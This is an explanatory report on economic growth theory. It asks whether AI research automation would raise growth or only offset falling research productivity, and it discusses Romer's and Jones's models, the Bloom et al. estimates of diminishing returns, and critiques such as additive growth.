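# Will AI Raise Economic Growth or Only Offset Falling Research Productivity?

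## How research produces growth

Income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 2 percent a year for the past 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021). Economists attribute most of that growth to better technology, which they say comes largely from research, meaning the deliberate search for new designs, materials and methods. The amount of research has increased many times over since the 1930s, but the growth rate of income has not risen with it, so each unit of research seems to produce less growth than it once did.

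Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do part of the work of research, such as writing code or predicting the shapes of proteins, and economists disagree about what will follow. Some expect AI only to offset falling research productivity, which would keep growth near 2 percent. Others think automated research will speed up further research until growth becomes explosive. A third group expects growth to rise slowly, over decades, and a fourth doubts that a shortage of ideas ever held growth back. The first three groups disagree mostly about the values to put into one small model, while the fourth objects to the model itself.

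### Ideas and total factor productivity

Any number of people can use the same design at once, unlike a lorry or an hour of a machinist's time. Economists call this property nonrivalry, and Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on it. His example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it doesn't need to design the drive again. If it had instead spent 20,000 hours on the design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive, two factories and 200 workers would produce three times the original amount of storage. Doubling every input, including the work that goes into ideas, therefore more than doubles output.

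Nonrivalry also explains why ideas can raise everyone's income. Jones points out that making a million workers more productive with computers requires a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per worker.

Firms pay for much of this research because a patent gives them control over the product. But rival inventors can still read the patent and learn from it. In Romer's model, a new design therefore both makes a new product possible and adds to the knowledge that all later researchers can use.

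Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists measure their effect on output. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists calculate its growth by subtracting the contribution of additional labour and capital from output growth. TFP growth is the usual measure of technical progress, but because it includes all the remaining growth, it also reflects things other than technology.

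Of the 2 percent annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s, Jones attributes about 0.5 percentage points to longer schooling and 0.2 to a rising share of people in work. That leaves 1.3 points for TFP. He attributes 0.3 of these to better use of existing talent and capital, partly because discrimination against women and Black Americans declined, and the remaining 1.0 to ideas. He describes the split as back-of-the-envelope, but it explains why models of research so often start from 1 percent growth when the headline figure is 2 percent.

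### From research effort to growth

The starting point is an identity, which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use to frame their evidence:

**growth rate of technology = research productivity × research effort**

Economists usually measure research effort, the quantity of research input, as spending on research and development divided by a researcher's wage, which gives an effective number of researchers. Research productivity is growth divided by research effort, so growth equals effort times productivity by definition. If effort doubles and growth stays the same, research productivity has halved. A theory of growth also has to explain why research productivity changes. It does this with an ideas production function, an equation that gives the flow of new ideas from research effort and the existing stock of ideas.

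In Romer's version, the flow of new designs equals a constant times the number of researchers times the stock of existing designs. An engineer today with the same schooling as one a century ago gets more done because she can draw on a hundred years of solved problems. Dividing both sides by the stock of designs gives a growth rate equal to the constant times the number of researchers. Research productivity therefore never changes, so a fixed number of researchers sustains the same growth rate forever, and doubling their number permanently doubles the rate.

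This very strong result depends on the flow of new designs rising in exact proportion to the stock of existing ones. Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose this form partly because it was easy to work with. He also saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running down.

Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial countries contradicts the prediction. Research had expanded and growth had not sped up. He kept most of Romer's model and changed the ideas production function, which in current notation reads:

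**TFP growth = c × R × A⁻ᵝ**

Here c is a constant, R is research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent β (beta), the diminishing-returns parameter, determines how fast research gets harder as technology advances. If β is zero, the equation reduces to Romer's. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves research productivity. If β is 3.1, a doubling cuts research productivity to less than an eighth, and researchers must put in more than eight times the effort to maintain the same growth.

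At values below 1, past discoveries still help researchers make new ones, but not enough to keep growth constant without more effort. At values above 1, as Jones explains, even improvements of a fixed absolute size get harder to find.

Many economists also account for duplication, a second source of diminishing returns, because ten laboratories working at the same time may pursue the same result. They raise R to a power λ (lambda) that is usually below 1. A λ below 1 lowers the estimate of β, because some of the fall in research productivity is then attributed to duplication instead of the advance of technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports two estimates of β by Bloom and colleagues for the US economy from 1930 to 2015, 3.1 without duplication and 2.4 with λ at three quarters.

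Long-run growth follows in one step. TFP can grow at a constant rate only if R × A⁻ᵝ stays constant, and for that R has to grow β times as fast as A. So, leaving duplication aside:

**long-run TFP growth = growth rate of research effort ÷ β**

In Romer's model, growth depends on the number of researchers, while in Jones's it depends on how fast that number grows. A country can raise the share of its people who do research, but that share cannot pass 100 percent, so in the end the number of human researchers grows no faster than the population. This is why Jones (1995) concluded that long-run growth depends on things like population growth, which economists normally take as given.

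Economists who fit this equation to data usually also assume that growth in ideas turns one for one into growth in output. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that this assumption leaves out the effects of changes in regulation or market structure. If researchers kept producing ideas at the same pace but the economy got less growth from them, the standard calculation would still show a fall in research productivity. Fort and colleagues also argue that an economist can always match the data by picking a different β for each period or industry, so a close fit is weak support for the theory.

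### A tenfold jump in research effort

Suppose, purely for illustration, that β is 3.1, TFP grows by 1 percent a year, and research effort grows by 3.1 percent a year, just enough to sustain that TFP growth. AI then causes a single, sudden tenfold increase in research effort. Later TFP growth depends partly on whether effort keeps growing from its new level.

| Years after the jump | TFP growth if effort keeps growing at 3.1% a year | TFP growth if effort stays flat |
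|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 29 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

A tenfold jump in research effort at first raises growth from 1 percent to 10 percent, because the problems are no harder than before. But growth at that pace soon uses up the easier problems. A formula that Jones derives for such transitions implies that growth falls halfway back to 1 percent in about three years. If effort keeps growing, the growth rate returns towards 1 percent, but TFP is nearly 50 percent higher after a decade than it would have been without the jump, and about 2.1 times as high in the long run.

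If research effort stays flat after the jump, growth returns to 1 percent in about 29 years and keeps falling towards zero. After about 117 years, this economy falls behind one that had no jump but whose research effort kept growing by 3.1 percent a year.

Economists distinguish level effects, which leave income permanently higher but raise the growth rate only temporarily, from growth effects, which raise the growth rate permanently. In Jones's model, a one-off increase in research labour of any size has only a level effect.

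A level effect can still be large. Doubling TFP would raise income a great deal, and a series of level effects can sustain growth for a long time. Jones calculates that population growth, the only lasting source of growth in his model, accounts for about 20 percent of US growth since 1950. Most of the rest came from level effects such as more schooling, better use of talent and a rising share of people in research. None of these can continue indefinitely, which is why he thinks growth could slow markedly.

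How long a level effect lasts depends heavily on β. If an economy is growing at 2 percent and its long-run rate is 1 percent, then by Jones's figures growth takes 14 years to fall halfway back to the long-run rate when β is 3, and 203 years when β is 0.2, the value he gives for computer chips. In a field with such a low β, nobody alive at the time of the jump could tell it from a permanent acceleration.

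Growth can rise permanently only if research effort permanently grows faster. With β at 3.1, TFP growth of 2 percent a year requires effort to grow by 6.2 percent a year, doubling about every 11 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a far more extreme case, in which technology advances at ten times its usual pace for a decade. Using the lower β of 2.4 and allowing for duplication, they find that effort would have to jump about 21-fold to reach that pace immediately, then grow by 40 percent a year to hold it, a total rise of more than 600-fold over the decade. The human research workforce, which they say grows by about 4 percent a year, could not come close to supplying that increase.

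The other route to lasting acceleration is a feedback loop in which better technology or higher output leads to more research, which in turn improves technology and raises output. An economy cannot use its output to manufacture human researchers, but it can build more computers, which could run AI that does research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) shows that models like Jones's generally produce explosive growth once reinvested output can increase the supply of labour.

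### Offset, acceleration and explosive growth

If AI only offsets falling research productivity, income per person keeps growing by about 2 percent a year and TFP by about 1 percent. AI would then appear to have had no effect on growth. Yet with β at 3.1, total research effort would have to double about every 22 years, with AI supplying whatever human researchers no longer could. If research effort grew by only 1 percent a year instead, TFP growth would fall towards 0.3 percent. The benefit of AI in an offset is the difference between that slower growth and actual growth, which nobody can observe directly.

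Acceleration means that growth rises above its historical rate and stays there, whether at 2.5 percent or 20 percent. The temporary burst in the tenfold example does not meet this definition, although an observer might easily mistake it for acceleration during the first decade or two. Even a huge acceleration need not be explosive. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe an economy in which machines can do all the work but natural resources keep a fixed 5 percent share of income. The growth rate rises more than tenfold and then stays constant. This gain comes from automating production. They are less sure about the effect of automating research alone, which speeds growth up in some models and leaves it bounded in others.

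Explosive growth is the extreme form of acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Suppose TFP grows by 1 percent a year today and every doubling of technology also doubles the growth rate. The first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, and the one after that 12.5. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit within 100 years, at which point technology in the model becomes infinite. No real economy could reach that point, because something the model leaves out, such as energy or materials, would limit growth first. The serious claim is that growth could keep speeding up for long enough to transform the economy before it reached such a limit.

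Steady 2 percent growth is fairly recent. Trammell and Korinek point out that constant growth looks like the anomaly over longer stretches of history. The world's growth rate clearly rose with the Industrial Revolution, and they see no reason to insist that it cannot rise again.

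## The evidence that research productivity has fallen

If research productivity were constant, as Romer assumed, a country that did twenty times as much research would grow twenty times as fast. Bloom and colleagues tested this on the US economy since the 1930s, then on computer chips, four crops, medical research and publicly traded firms. In almost every case, the amount of research had risen greatly but progress had not sped up.

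### Counting research and ideas

Bloom and colleagues measure research spending across the whole economy using the national accounts' figure for investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. They use the average income of men with at least four years of college as the researcher's wage. The economist Matt Clancy (2023) illustrates the calculation in an essay for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*. Suppose scientists earned $20,000 a year in 1950 and $80,000 in 2000, after inflation, while an industry's research budget rose from $20 million to $80 million. The budget would pay for 1,000 scientists in either year, so effort has not changed. The industry may employ fewer than 1,000 scientists, because its budget also covers equipment and materials.

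Dividing research spending by wages instead of prices makes the test fair to Romer's theory. In models like his, a fixed team of researchers can sustain growth because the economy gets richer and supplies them with better tools. Dividing by a price index would count those better tools as extra research effort, so research productivity would appear to fall even if the theory were true.

To measure research output, Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises technology by a fixed percentage. They admit that this is a convenient definition, and that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Several critics have since attacked the definition.

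### The whole economy

US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth fell by a little under half. Together these changes imply a 41-fold fall in research productivity. Most of that fall comes from the growth in effort, and the slowdown in TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research that often to keep growth steady. These figures apply to TFP growth of about 1.5 percent a year, the average over the period. At 1 percent a year, researchers use up the easier problems more slowly, so research has to double only every 22 years to sustain that growth.

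American growth also draws on foreign research, which these figures leave out. But in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) counted researchers in all the rich countries, then added China and Russia, and found that the decline was about as large or larger.

National totals can still make research productivity appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose an economy grows from 100 researchers improving 10 products to 1,000 researchers improving 100 products. Each product still has ten researchers and improves as fast as before, so the economy has ten times as many researchers but the same growth rate. Several economists made this argument in the late 1990s to defend the idea that research productivity is constant, and it is why Bloom and colleagues later studied single technologies.

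### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

For each technology, Bloom and colleagues compared the growth in research effort with the fall in research productivity. They calculated β only where they measured progress as a percentage growth rate, which excludes medicine.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.1 |
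| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Soybeans, seed research | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 |
| Wheat, seed research | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 |
| Cotton, seed research | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold | – |
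| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | – |
| Firms' sales | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 |

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant since 1971. They add up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, and find that the same doubling took 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

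The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. IBM and Toshiba worked on many things besides chips, and the semiconductor share of Intel's patents fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. Weighting each firm's spending by the semiconductor share of its patents reduces the fall to 8-fold, while a broader count raises it to 26-fold. In 2020 Nintil, a blog about science and technology, reworked the data using only the equipment makers and TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design. This should exclude spending on better designs rather than smaller transistors, yet the number of effective researchers still rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015. Part of the decline may come from Intel getting worse at research, since its research spending had grown much faster than that of its rival AMD, whose processors later improved more. But no plausible choice of firms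 made the decline disappear.

Crops are easier to compare over time, because an ear of corn today is much like an ear of corn in 1960. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year, while research on better seeds grew many times over. Research productivity falls less if the count also includes research on pesticides and herbicides, which expanded less. Corn research then rises 5-fold and its productivity falls 12-fold. Cotton is the one clear exception among the case studies, because its research productivity then rises by about two thirds.

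Research productivity in medicine has to be measured differently. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show almost no trend since 1970, so Bloom and colleagues divide the number of approvals by research effort. By this measure, drug research was one-eleventh as productive in 2007 as in 1970, then recovered somewhat as approvals picked up. For cancer and heart disease, they estimate how many years of life falling death rates saved, and divide by the number of clinical trials or published papers on the disease. In 1985, each cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one. When they count all publications instead of trials, research productivity for cancer as a whole falls only by a factor of 1.2 since 1975, partly because it rose until the mid-1980s before declining.

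The firm data cover far more of the economy, but they are the weakest evidence. Bloom and colleagues studied publicly traded US companies that reported research spending, using growth in sales, employment, stock-market value or sales per worker as a stand-in for ideas. Among the 469 firms they could follow for three decades, sales growth per unit of research fell 9-fold on average, though about 12 percent of the firms became more productive at research. Sales can grow for reasons unrelated to ideas, such as entry into a new market. The main sample also excludes decades in which a firm's sales shrank, but the fall is still 6- to 8-fold when Bloom and colleagues include slow-growing and shrinking firms.

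Boeing and Hünermund repeated the firm study for Germany and China in 2020. According to *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, in Clancy's newsletter What's New Under the Sun, the decline in Germany was similar to the American one, and the decline in China was much steeper. The cause is therefore unlikely to be specific to the United States. Clancy also describes a study by Miyagawa and Ishikawa of five rich countries between 1996 and 2015. Research productivity in manufacturing fell in all five, but the results for information services were mixed, with a rise in Germany.

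### Why chips have such a low β

Research productivity fell faster in chips, at 6.8 percent a year, than in the economy as a whole, at a little over 5 percent. Yet chips have by far the lowest positive β in the table. The two facts fit together because β measures how much harder research gets for each step forward in technology, however long the step takes:

**β = annual fall in research productivity ÷ annual growth of the technology**

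β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate of growth. It is about 0.2 for chips (7% divided by 35%) and more than 3 for the economy (about 5% divided by 1.5%). Bloom and colleagues put the economy's β at 3.4 in their 2017 working paper and 3.1 in the published version.

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the research needed to keep up that pace doubled about four times. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, TFP doubled less than twice, while research productivity halved more than five times. Research productivity thus fell by about 13 percent for each doubling of transistors per chip, and by nearly 90 percent for each doubling of TFP.

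Chip research looks so unproductive today because the industry has already improved chips so much. Bloom and colleagues suggest that firms kept funding it because computing is a general-purpose technology, which spreads through the whole economy and prompts further inventions, so better chips were worth paying for even as they became more expensive to develop.

How much AI could do depends heavily on β. A tenfold increase in research effort eventually about doubles TFP when β is 3.1, but it would improve a technology with a β of 0.2 by a factor of 100,000. Physical limits would probably prevent a gain that large, but a low β still leaves much more room for improvement. Forecasts of AI's effect on its own software also depend on β.

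The economy's β is an average across activities whose values range from 0.2 for chips to about 7 for corn. If AI concentrates its research in fields with a low β, overall growth could respond more than the average implies, at least until the slower fields limit it.

### Why research might get harder

The simplest explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first. Once chemists have tested the obvious compounds, later chemists have to try less obvious ones. The cancer data suggest that research in a field can become easier for a while before it becomes harder, perhaps because an early breakthrough opens up new problems.

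Nintil reasonably asks why research problems should get harder faster than the tools improve. The particle colliders at CERN are far more complicated than Marie Curie's laboratory, but the physicists who build them have computers and better materials, which Curie lacked. Nintil has no answer, and the data from Bloom and colleagues don't explain it either. They show only that, on balance, the problems have become harder faster than the tools have improved.

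In 2009, Benjamin Jones proposed another cause, which economists call the burden of knowledge. Each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. He found that inventors were getting older at their first patent and that research teams were getting larger, as one would expect if one person could no longer master enough of a field. On this account, there may be as many discoveries left to make as ever, but researchers spend more of their lives learning enough to make one.

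Clancy calculates that before the 1970s, nearly 90 percent of science Nobel Prizes went to discoveries published within the previous 20 years, compared with about half today. Patents and papers also cite older work than they used to. These trends are consistent with a growing burden of knowledge, but they would also appear if recent discoveries were less important.

Other explanations are institutional. Companies have withdrawn from basic science, the scientific workforce has aged, and universities may reward citations more than discoveries. Large firms may spend more on research meant to keep competitors out. Drug companies may repeat one another's failed experiments because they don't publish their failures. Fort and colleagues find that patents per unit of research have risen, which fits their objection that the economy may be getting less growth from its ideas.

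A single β combines causes that have different implications for AI. Developers train a model on the literature once and can run any number of copies, so AI could avoid much of the education that each new human researcher needs. If the burden of knowledge explains most of the decline, forecasts of automated research based on the historical β are too pessimistic. AI gets no such advantage if the easy discoveries are gone, because it faces the same remaining problems as human researchers.

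### Did the researchers change their goals?

Research could be more productive than it looks if it has moved towards goals that Bloom and colleagues don't measure. Crop scientists try to raise yields, but they also breed plants that need less pesticide or survive a drought. Chip engineers have put a growing share of their effort into saving energy.

What's New Under the Sun tests this objection by calculating how much research would have had to shift to other goals. Corn research grew between 6- and 20-fold, so the share devoted to yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95 percent for research productivity to stay constant. For chips, the share of research aimed at fitting in more transistors would have had to fall from 100 percent in 1970 to about 5 percent in 2015. Some shift is likely, but hardly one that large, so research productivity probably fell by less than estimated but still fell.

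A related criticism is that progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology, as when cars replaced horses, rather than from better versions of old ones. This is a fair criticism of the corn evidence, but less so of the medical evidence, where the figures for years of life saved include successive new kinds of treatment. It applies little to economy-wide TFP, which in principle reflects new products as well as improved ones. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that all the additional research might have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number of researchers kept inventing new ones at a constant rate. Research on new products would then be as productive as before. They consider this unlikely because they know of no growth model in which a growing population would produce that pattern.

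### Constant amounts or constant percentages

Whether research productivity has fallen can depend on whether growth is measured in absolute or percentage terms, as Clancy's corn example shows. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Because yields went from about 100 bushels to about 150, the same annual gain was 1.5 percent at the start and 1 percent at the end. By the definition Bloom and colleagues use, research productivity fell by a third, even though roughly the same amount of research still added about as many bushels each year.

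Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that TFP in the whole economy grows by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. A forecaster in 1983 who knew US TFP since 1947 would have predicted its path up to 2019 much more accurately by assuming constant amounts. If TFP in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. The growth rate therefore starts near 2.5 percent, halves after 40 years and reaches about 1 percent after 60, even though the annual increase stays the same. Across 23 countries, ten-year forecasts that assume constant percentages have errors 30 to 60 percent larger than forecasts that assume constant amounts.

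A comment in an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, relays a critique of this work that exponential curves do better over longer periods, and that the straight line does better on recent data mainly because of how Philippon models random errors. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) have since run a more demanding test in *Is Growth Additive?* (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve, not Charles Jones.) They let the trend drift over time in both models and start in 1890 with a strong presumption that growth occurs in constant percentages. By 2022, the evidence has shifted almost all the weight to growth in constant amounts. The result held across several specifications, although they acknowledge they could not rule out a gently upward-curving path.

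The criticism of the measure is serious, but it concerns the path of TFP, and research productivity also depends on effort. Clancy's example holds effort constant, whereas Bloom and colleagues estimate that the economy's research effort rose 23-fold. Over the same period, TFP roughly tripled and its growth rate fell by a little under half, so the amount added each year rose less than twofold. On that rough calculation, the amount added per effective researcher still fell more than tenfold. Research productivity also fell in Bloom and colleagues' medical figures, which were measured in constant amounts from the start, as numbers of drugs and years of life.

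Anyone who accepts the figures for research effort can therefore treat the dispute as one about wording. They can say "percentage growth is getting harder to sustain" instead of "ideas are getting harder to find", but β stays around 3 and AI has just as much to offset.

Callum Jones and colleagues dispute those figures because formal research spending captures only a fraction of innovative work and data from before the Second World War are mostly missing. Their results suggest a β close to 1. If that is right and TFP rises by constant amounts, true innovative effort must have been roughly constant since the war, and the growth in recorded research must reflect something else, such as firms moving informal tinkering into official laboratories. That seems unlikely to explain a 23-fold rise, but nobody has a good enough measure of informal innovation to settle the question.

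If they are right and β is 1, the same tenfold jump eventually makes TFP ten times as high, rather than about twice as high.

Growth by constant amounts also implies a gloomier baseline. If Philippon's linear trend continues, TFP growth will fall from about 0.8 percent a year now to about 0.65 percent by 2060. AI would then have to add a good deal just to keep growth at 1 percent. But the amounts have not always been constant. Callum Jones and colleagues find that the annual gain more than tripled between the early twentieth century and 1950, a change Philippon connects to the spread of electricity. In the NBER version of *Is Growth Additive?*, they call US growth "conditionally additive": the size of the annual gain can change, but it does not depend on how high TFP already is. AI could cause another such jump, but neither model is much use for predicting it, since neither would have predicted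 the last one.

### Less talented researchers, or too few laboratories

When a profession grows many times over, it probably recruits people with less talent for it. Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2024 that this could explain part of the decline in research productivity. The average researcher might be less able to solve problems that are no harder than before.

Bloom and colleagues partly account for this by dividing research spending by graduate wages, so a less talented recruit on a lower salary counts as less than one full researcher. This works only if pay follows ability, which Nintil finds plausible in the chip industry and doubtful in universities. Dividing by graduate wages may also exaggerate the growth in research effort. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, and graduate wages would then rise more slowly than pay for a given level of ability.

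As a check, Bloom and colleagues added one percentage point a year to wage growth. This lowered the economy's β from 3.1 to 2.5, and it would shrink the 41-fold fall in research productivity over the whole period to about 20-fold. Using GDP per person instead of wages gave a β of 2.6 for the economy. The β for chips stayed at 0.2 in both checks.

This criticism changes the forecast somewhat. With β at 2.5, a tenfold jump in effort eventually raises TFP about 2.5-fold instead of 2.1-fold. The criticism also implies that AI has an advantage over hiring more people. Hiring lowers researchers' average talent regardless of how hard the problems are, but the millionth copy of a model is as capable as the first.

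Growiec and co-authors suggested in 2022 that research equipment may have grown more slowly than research labour. If universities and firms hired scientists faster than they built laboratories, each scientist would achieve less, even with equally good ideas to pursue.

The standard model already makes some allowance for equipment, because research spending includes it and the same effort buys better instruments as the economy grows. In Bloom and colleagues' version, a shortage of capital can lower measured research productivity only if the economy's whole stock of capital shrinks relative to its output. If capital earns a third of income, that ratio would have to fall by a factor of more than 1,600 to produce a 41-fold decline, and it has not fallen by anything close to that. An economy-wide shortage of capital therefore can't explain the decline. But the model assumes that laboratories keep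 pace with the rest of the economy, so it can't rule out a shortage confined to research.

If equipment was the constraint, β overstates how fast research problems get harder. But even a large supply of automated scientists would have to share the same limited equipment, so research would speed up only as fast as firms and governments could build laboratories. The exceptions are fields such as software and mathematics, where a computer is most of the equipment a researcher needs.

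## The view that AI will only keep growth from falling

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since the 1870s, a period in which electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all came into wide use. Growth was faster in some decades and slower in others, but none of these inventions moved income far from that trend for long.

Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, suggests that growth may have stayed near 2 percent only because inventors kept developing new general-purpose technologies before the gains from earlier ones ran out. Without electricity, engineers would have gone on refining the steam engine for smaller and smaller gains, and growth would have slowed. AI may be the next technology to postpone a slowdown, in which case growth would stay at 2 percent for a few more decades.

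In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) compares this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place, and adds that AI could help.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls this scenario "business as usual" and a "pessimistic view, but possible", though it isn't Jones's forecast. He also describes a scenario of rapid acceleration. In that scenario, AI automates most coding within a decade, then billions of virtual research assistants, running 100 times faster than people, invent better chips, robots and medicines, and eventually robots take over physical work too.

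Jones himself seems to have shifted towards expecting acceleration. In 2023 he thought it conceivable but "far from certain". In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed in September 2025, Jones (2025) described continued 2 percent growth as the worst case and said he found the argument for profound change over 25 years persuasive. He added that he had studied the straight line of steady growth since his doctoral dissertation, so he would be biased towards expecting more of the same.

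### Why growth would otherwise fall

The offset view rests on a claim about what would happen without AI, which is its best-supported part. Jones divides the 2 percent growth in US income per person since the 1950s among five sources. The last two rows of the table add up to the 1.0 percentage point that he attributes to ideas.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|
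| Longer schooling | 0.5 | It has nearly stopped |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | Only up to a limit |
| Better use of talent and capital | 0.3 | Only until the waste is gone |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 | Only up to a limit |
| A growing population | 0.3 | Yes, but it is slowing |

Rising schooling is one source of growth that is running out. Americans averaged about 4 years of schooling in 1900 and 13 by the end of the century, and each extra year makes a worker roughly 5 to 7 percent more productive. But the share of young people who finish high school levelled off in the 1990s at about 85 percent, and the share who finish a four-year college at about a third. Once the older, less educated workers have retired, little further growth will come from schooling.

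Research can expand further before it reaches a limit. The United States invested about 1 percent of its GDP in research, software and other intellectual property in the 1930s, and more than 6 percent in recent years. That share could rise to 10 percent, but it can't keep growing sixfold. The expansion already shows signs of slowing. The number of American researchers grew by 3.2 percent a year between 1981 and 2002 and by 2.1 percent a year over the following 12 years. In Japan the rate fell from 3.3 percent to 0.5 percent. Jones thinks this may be one reason why productivity growth also slowed in the early 2000s.

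If every source of growth except population growth ran out, income per person would grow by about 0.3 percent a year. At that rate it would take about 230 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. Even that rate assumes that the workforce keeps growing by 1 percent a year, which looks doubtful. Women in high-income countries have 1.7 children on average, below the level of just over two that keeps a population steady. If the number of people looking for ideas eventually shrinks, growth in Jones's model ends.

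The split between the last two rows is less certain than it looks in the table. Jones cannot estimate the two contributions separately, so he assumes that a 1 percent rise in research effort eventually raises income by a third of a percent, which is roughly what a β of 3 implies. If β were lower, population growth would account for more of past growth and could sustain faster growth in the future.

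Drawing more people into research could also delay the fall in growth. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, but in 1970 hardly anyone in either country could contribute to frontier research. Women made up 4 percent of inventors on patents in 1976 and only 12 percent in 2020. Bringing in more researchers from these groups could add to research effort for decades. This would be another one-off gain, but a large one, so growth is not about to drop to 0.3 percent even without AI.

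### What AI would have to add

Suppose β is 3.1 and human research effort grows by 1 percent a year, in line with the workforce. Long-run TFP growth is then effort growth divided by β, or only about 0.3 percent a year. To keep TFP growing at 1 percent, total effort must grow by 3.1 percent a year, so AI must add about 2.1 percentage points to effort growth.

Keeping growth from falling is easy for AI at first and gets harder. If AI starts from almost nothing and its work simply adds to people's, it has to do 19 percent of all research after 10 years, 40 percent after 25, nearly two thirds after 50 and 87 percent after a century. AI could therefore come to do most of the world's research without the growth rate changing.

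How much AI has to add to sustain TFP growth of 1 percent depends on β. If β is 2.5, the estimate that allows for less talented recruits, AI has to add only 1.5 points. If β is 1, the value that Callum Jones and colleagues favour, human researchers could sustain that growth by themselves, and AI would have nothing to offset. The view that AI will only offset falling research productivity therefore depends on research getting harder quite fast.

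But holding TFP growth at 1 percent would not be enough to keep income growing at 2 percent. The other percentage point came from schooling, employment and better use of talent, and if those gains end, ideas will have to supply both points. Research effort would first have to double to reach that faster pace and then grow by 6.2 percent a year, with AI providing 5.2 percentage points of that growth. Steady 2 percent income growth would then mean that AI had added far more than the growth statistics seemed to show.

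Some people would regard even that as a success. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, reports that labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by 2.3 percent a year between 1947 and 2007 and has grown by 1.6 percent a year since. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* attributes the slowdown to the exhaustion of the last wave of general-purpose technologies, mainly personal computers and the internet. Such waves typically bring 20 to 30 years of strong growth and then a lull. With luck, AI will start the next wave and bring growth back towards 2.3 percent.

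A rise in productivity growth from 1.6 to 2.3 percent a year would be an acceleration compared with the years since 2007, but compared with the whole postwar period it would only offset the slowdown. The difference matters because output per hour doubles in about 30 years at 2.3 percent and in about 44 at 1.6 percent. But a figure that ITIF itself cites suggests a larger increase. If AI automated 11.7 percent of the labour market over a decade, it would add about 1.2 points a year to productivity growth, raising it to about 2.8 percent, well above the postwar rate, though only for as long as the automation continued.

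### Models in which people still limit research

So far this report has treated AI as a quantity added to human effort. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* that a forecast also has to explain where improvements in AI come from. They build three models and conclude that AI alone may not be enough to speed up the production of ideas indefinitely.

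In the most useful of the three, AI makes researchers more productive, and progress in other technology makes AI researchers more productive in turn:

**growth of general technology = (AI × researchers)^λ ÷ (general technology)^β**

**growth of AI = (general technology × researchers)^λ ÷ (AI)^θ**

θ (theta) determines how fast AI research gets harder as AI improves, as β does for everything else. Almeida and colleagues set λ at 0.8, β at 3.1 and θ at 0.4. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, growth settles at 1.6 percent a year for general technology and 5.2 percent for AI.

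Without AI, the same equation gives growth of about 0.26 percent. AI therefore raises long-run growth sixfold, to well above the 1 percent that Jones attributes to ideas since the 1950s, so this is an odd result to cite against acceleration. The model does support the claim that growth depends on people, because growth is always 1.6 times the growth rate of the human research workforce. When Almeida and colleagues use US Census Bureau projections, in which population growth slows and turns negative this century, long-run growth in general technology falls from 0.8 percent to about zero.

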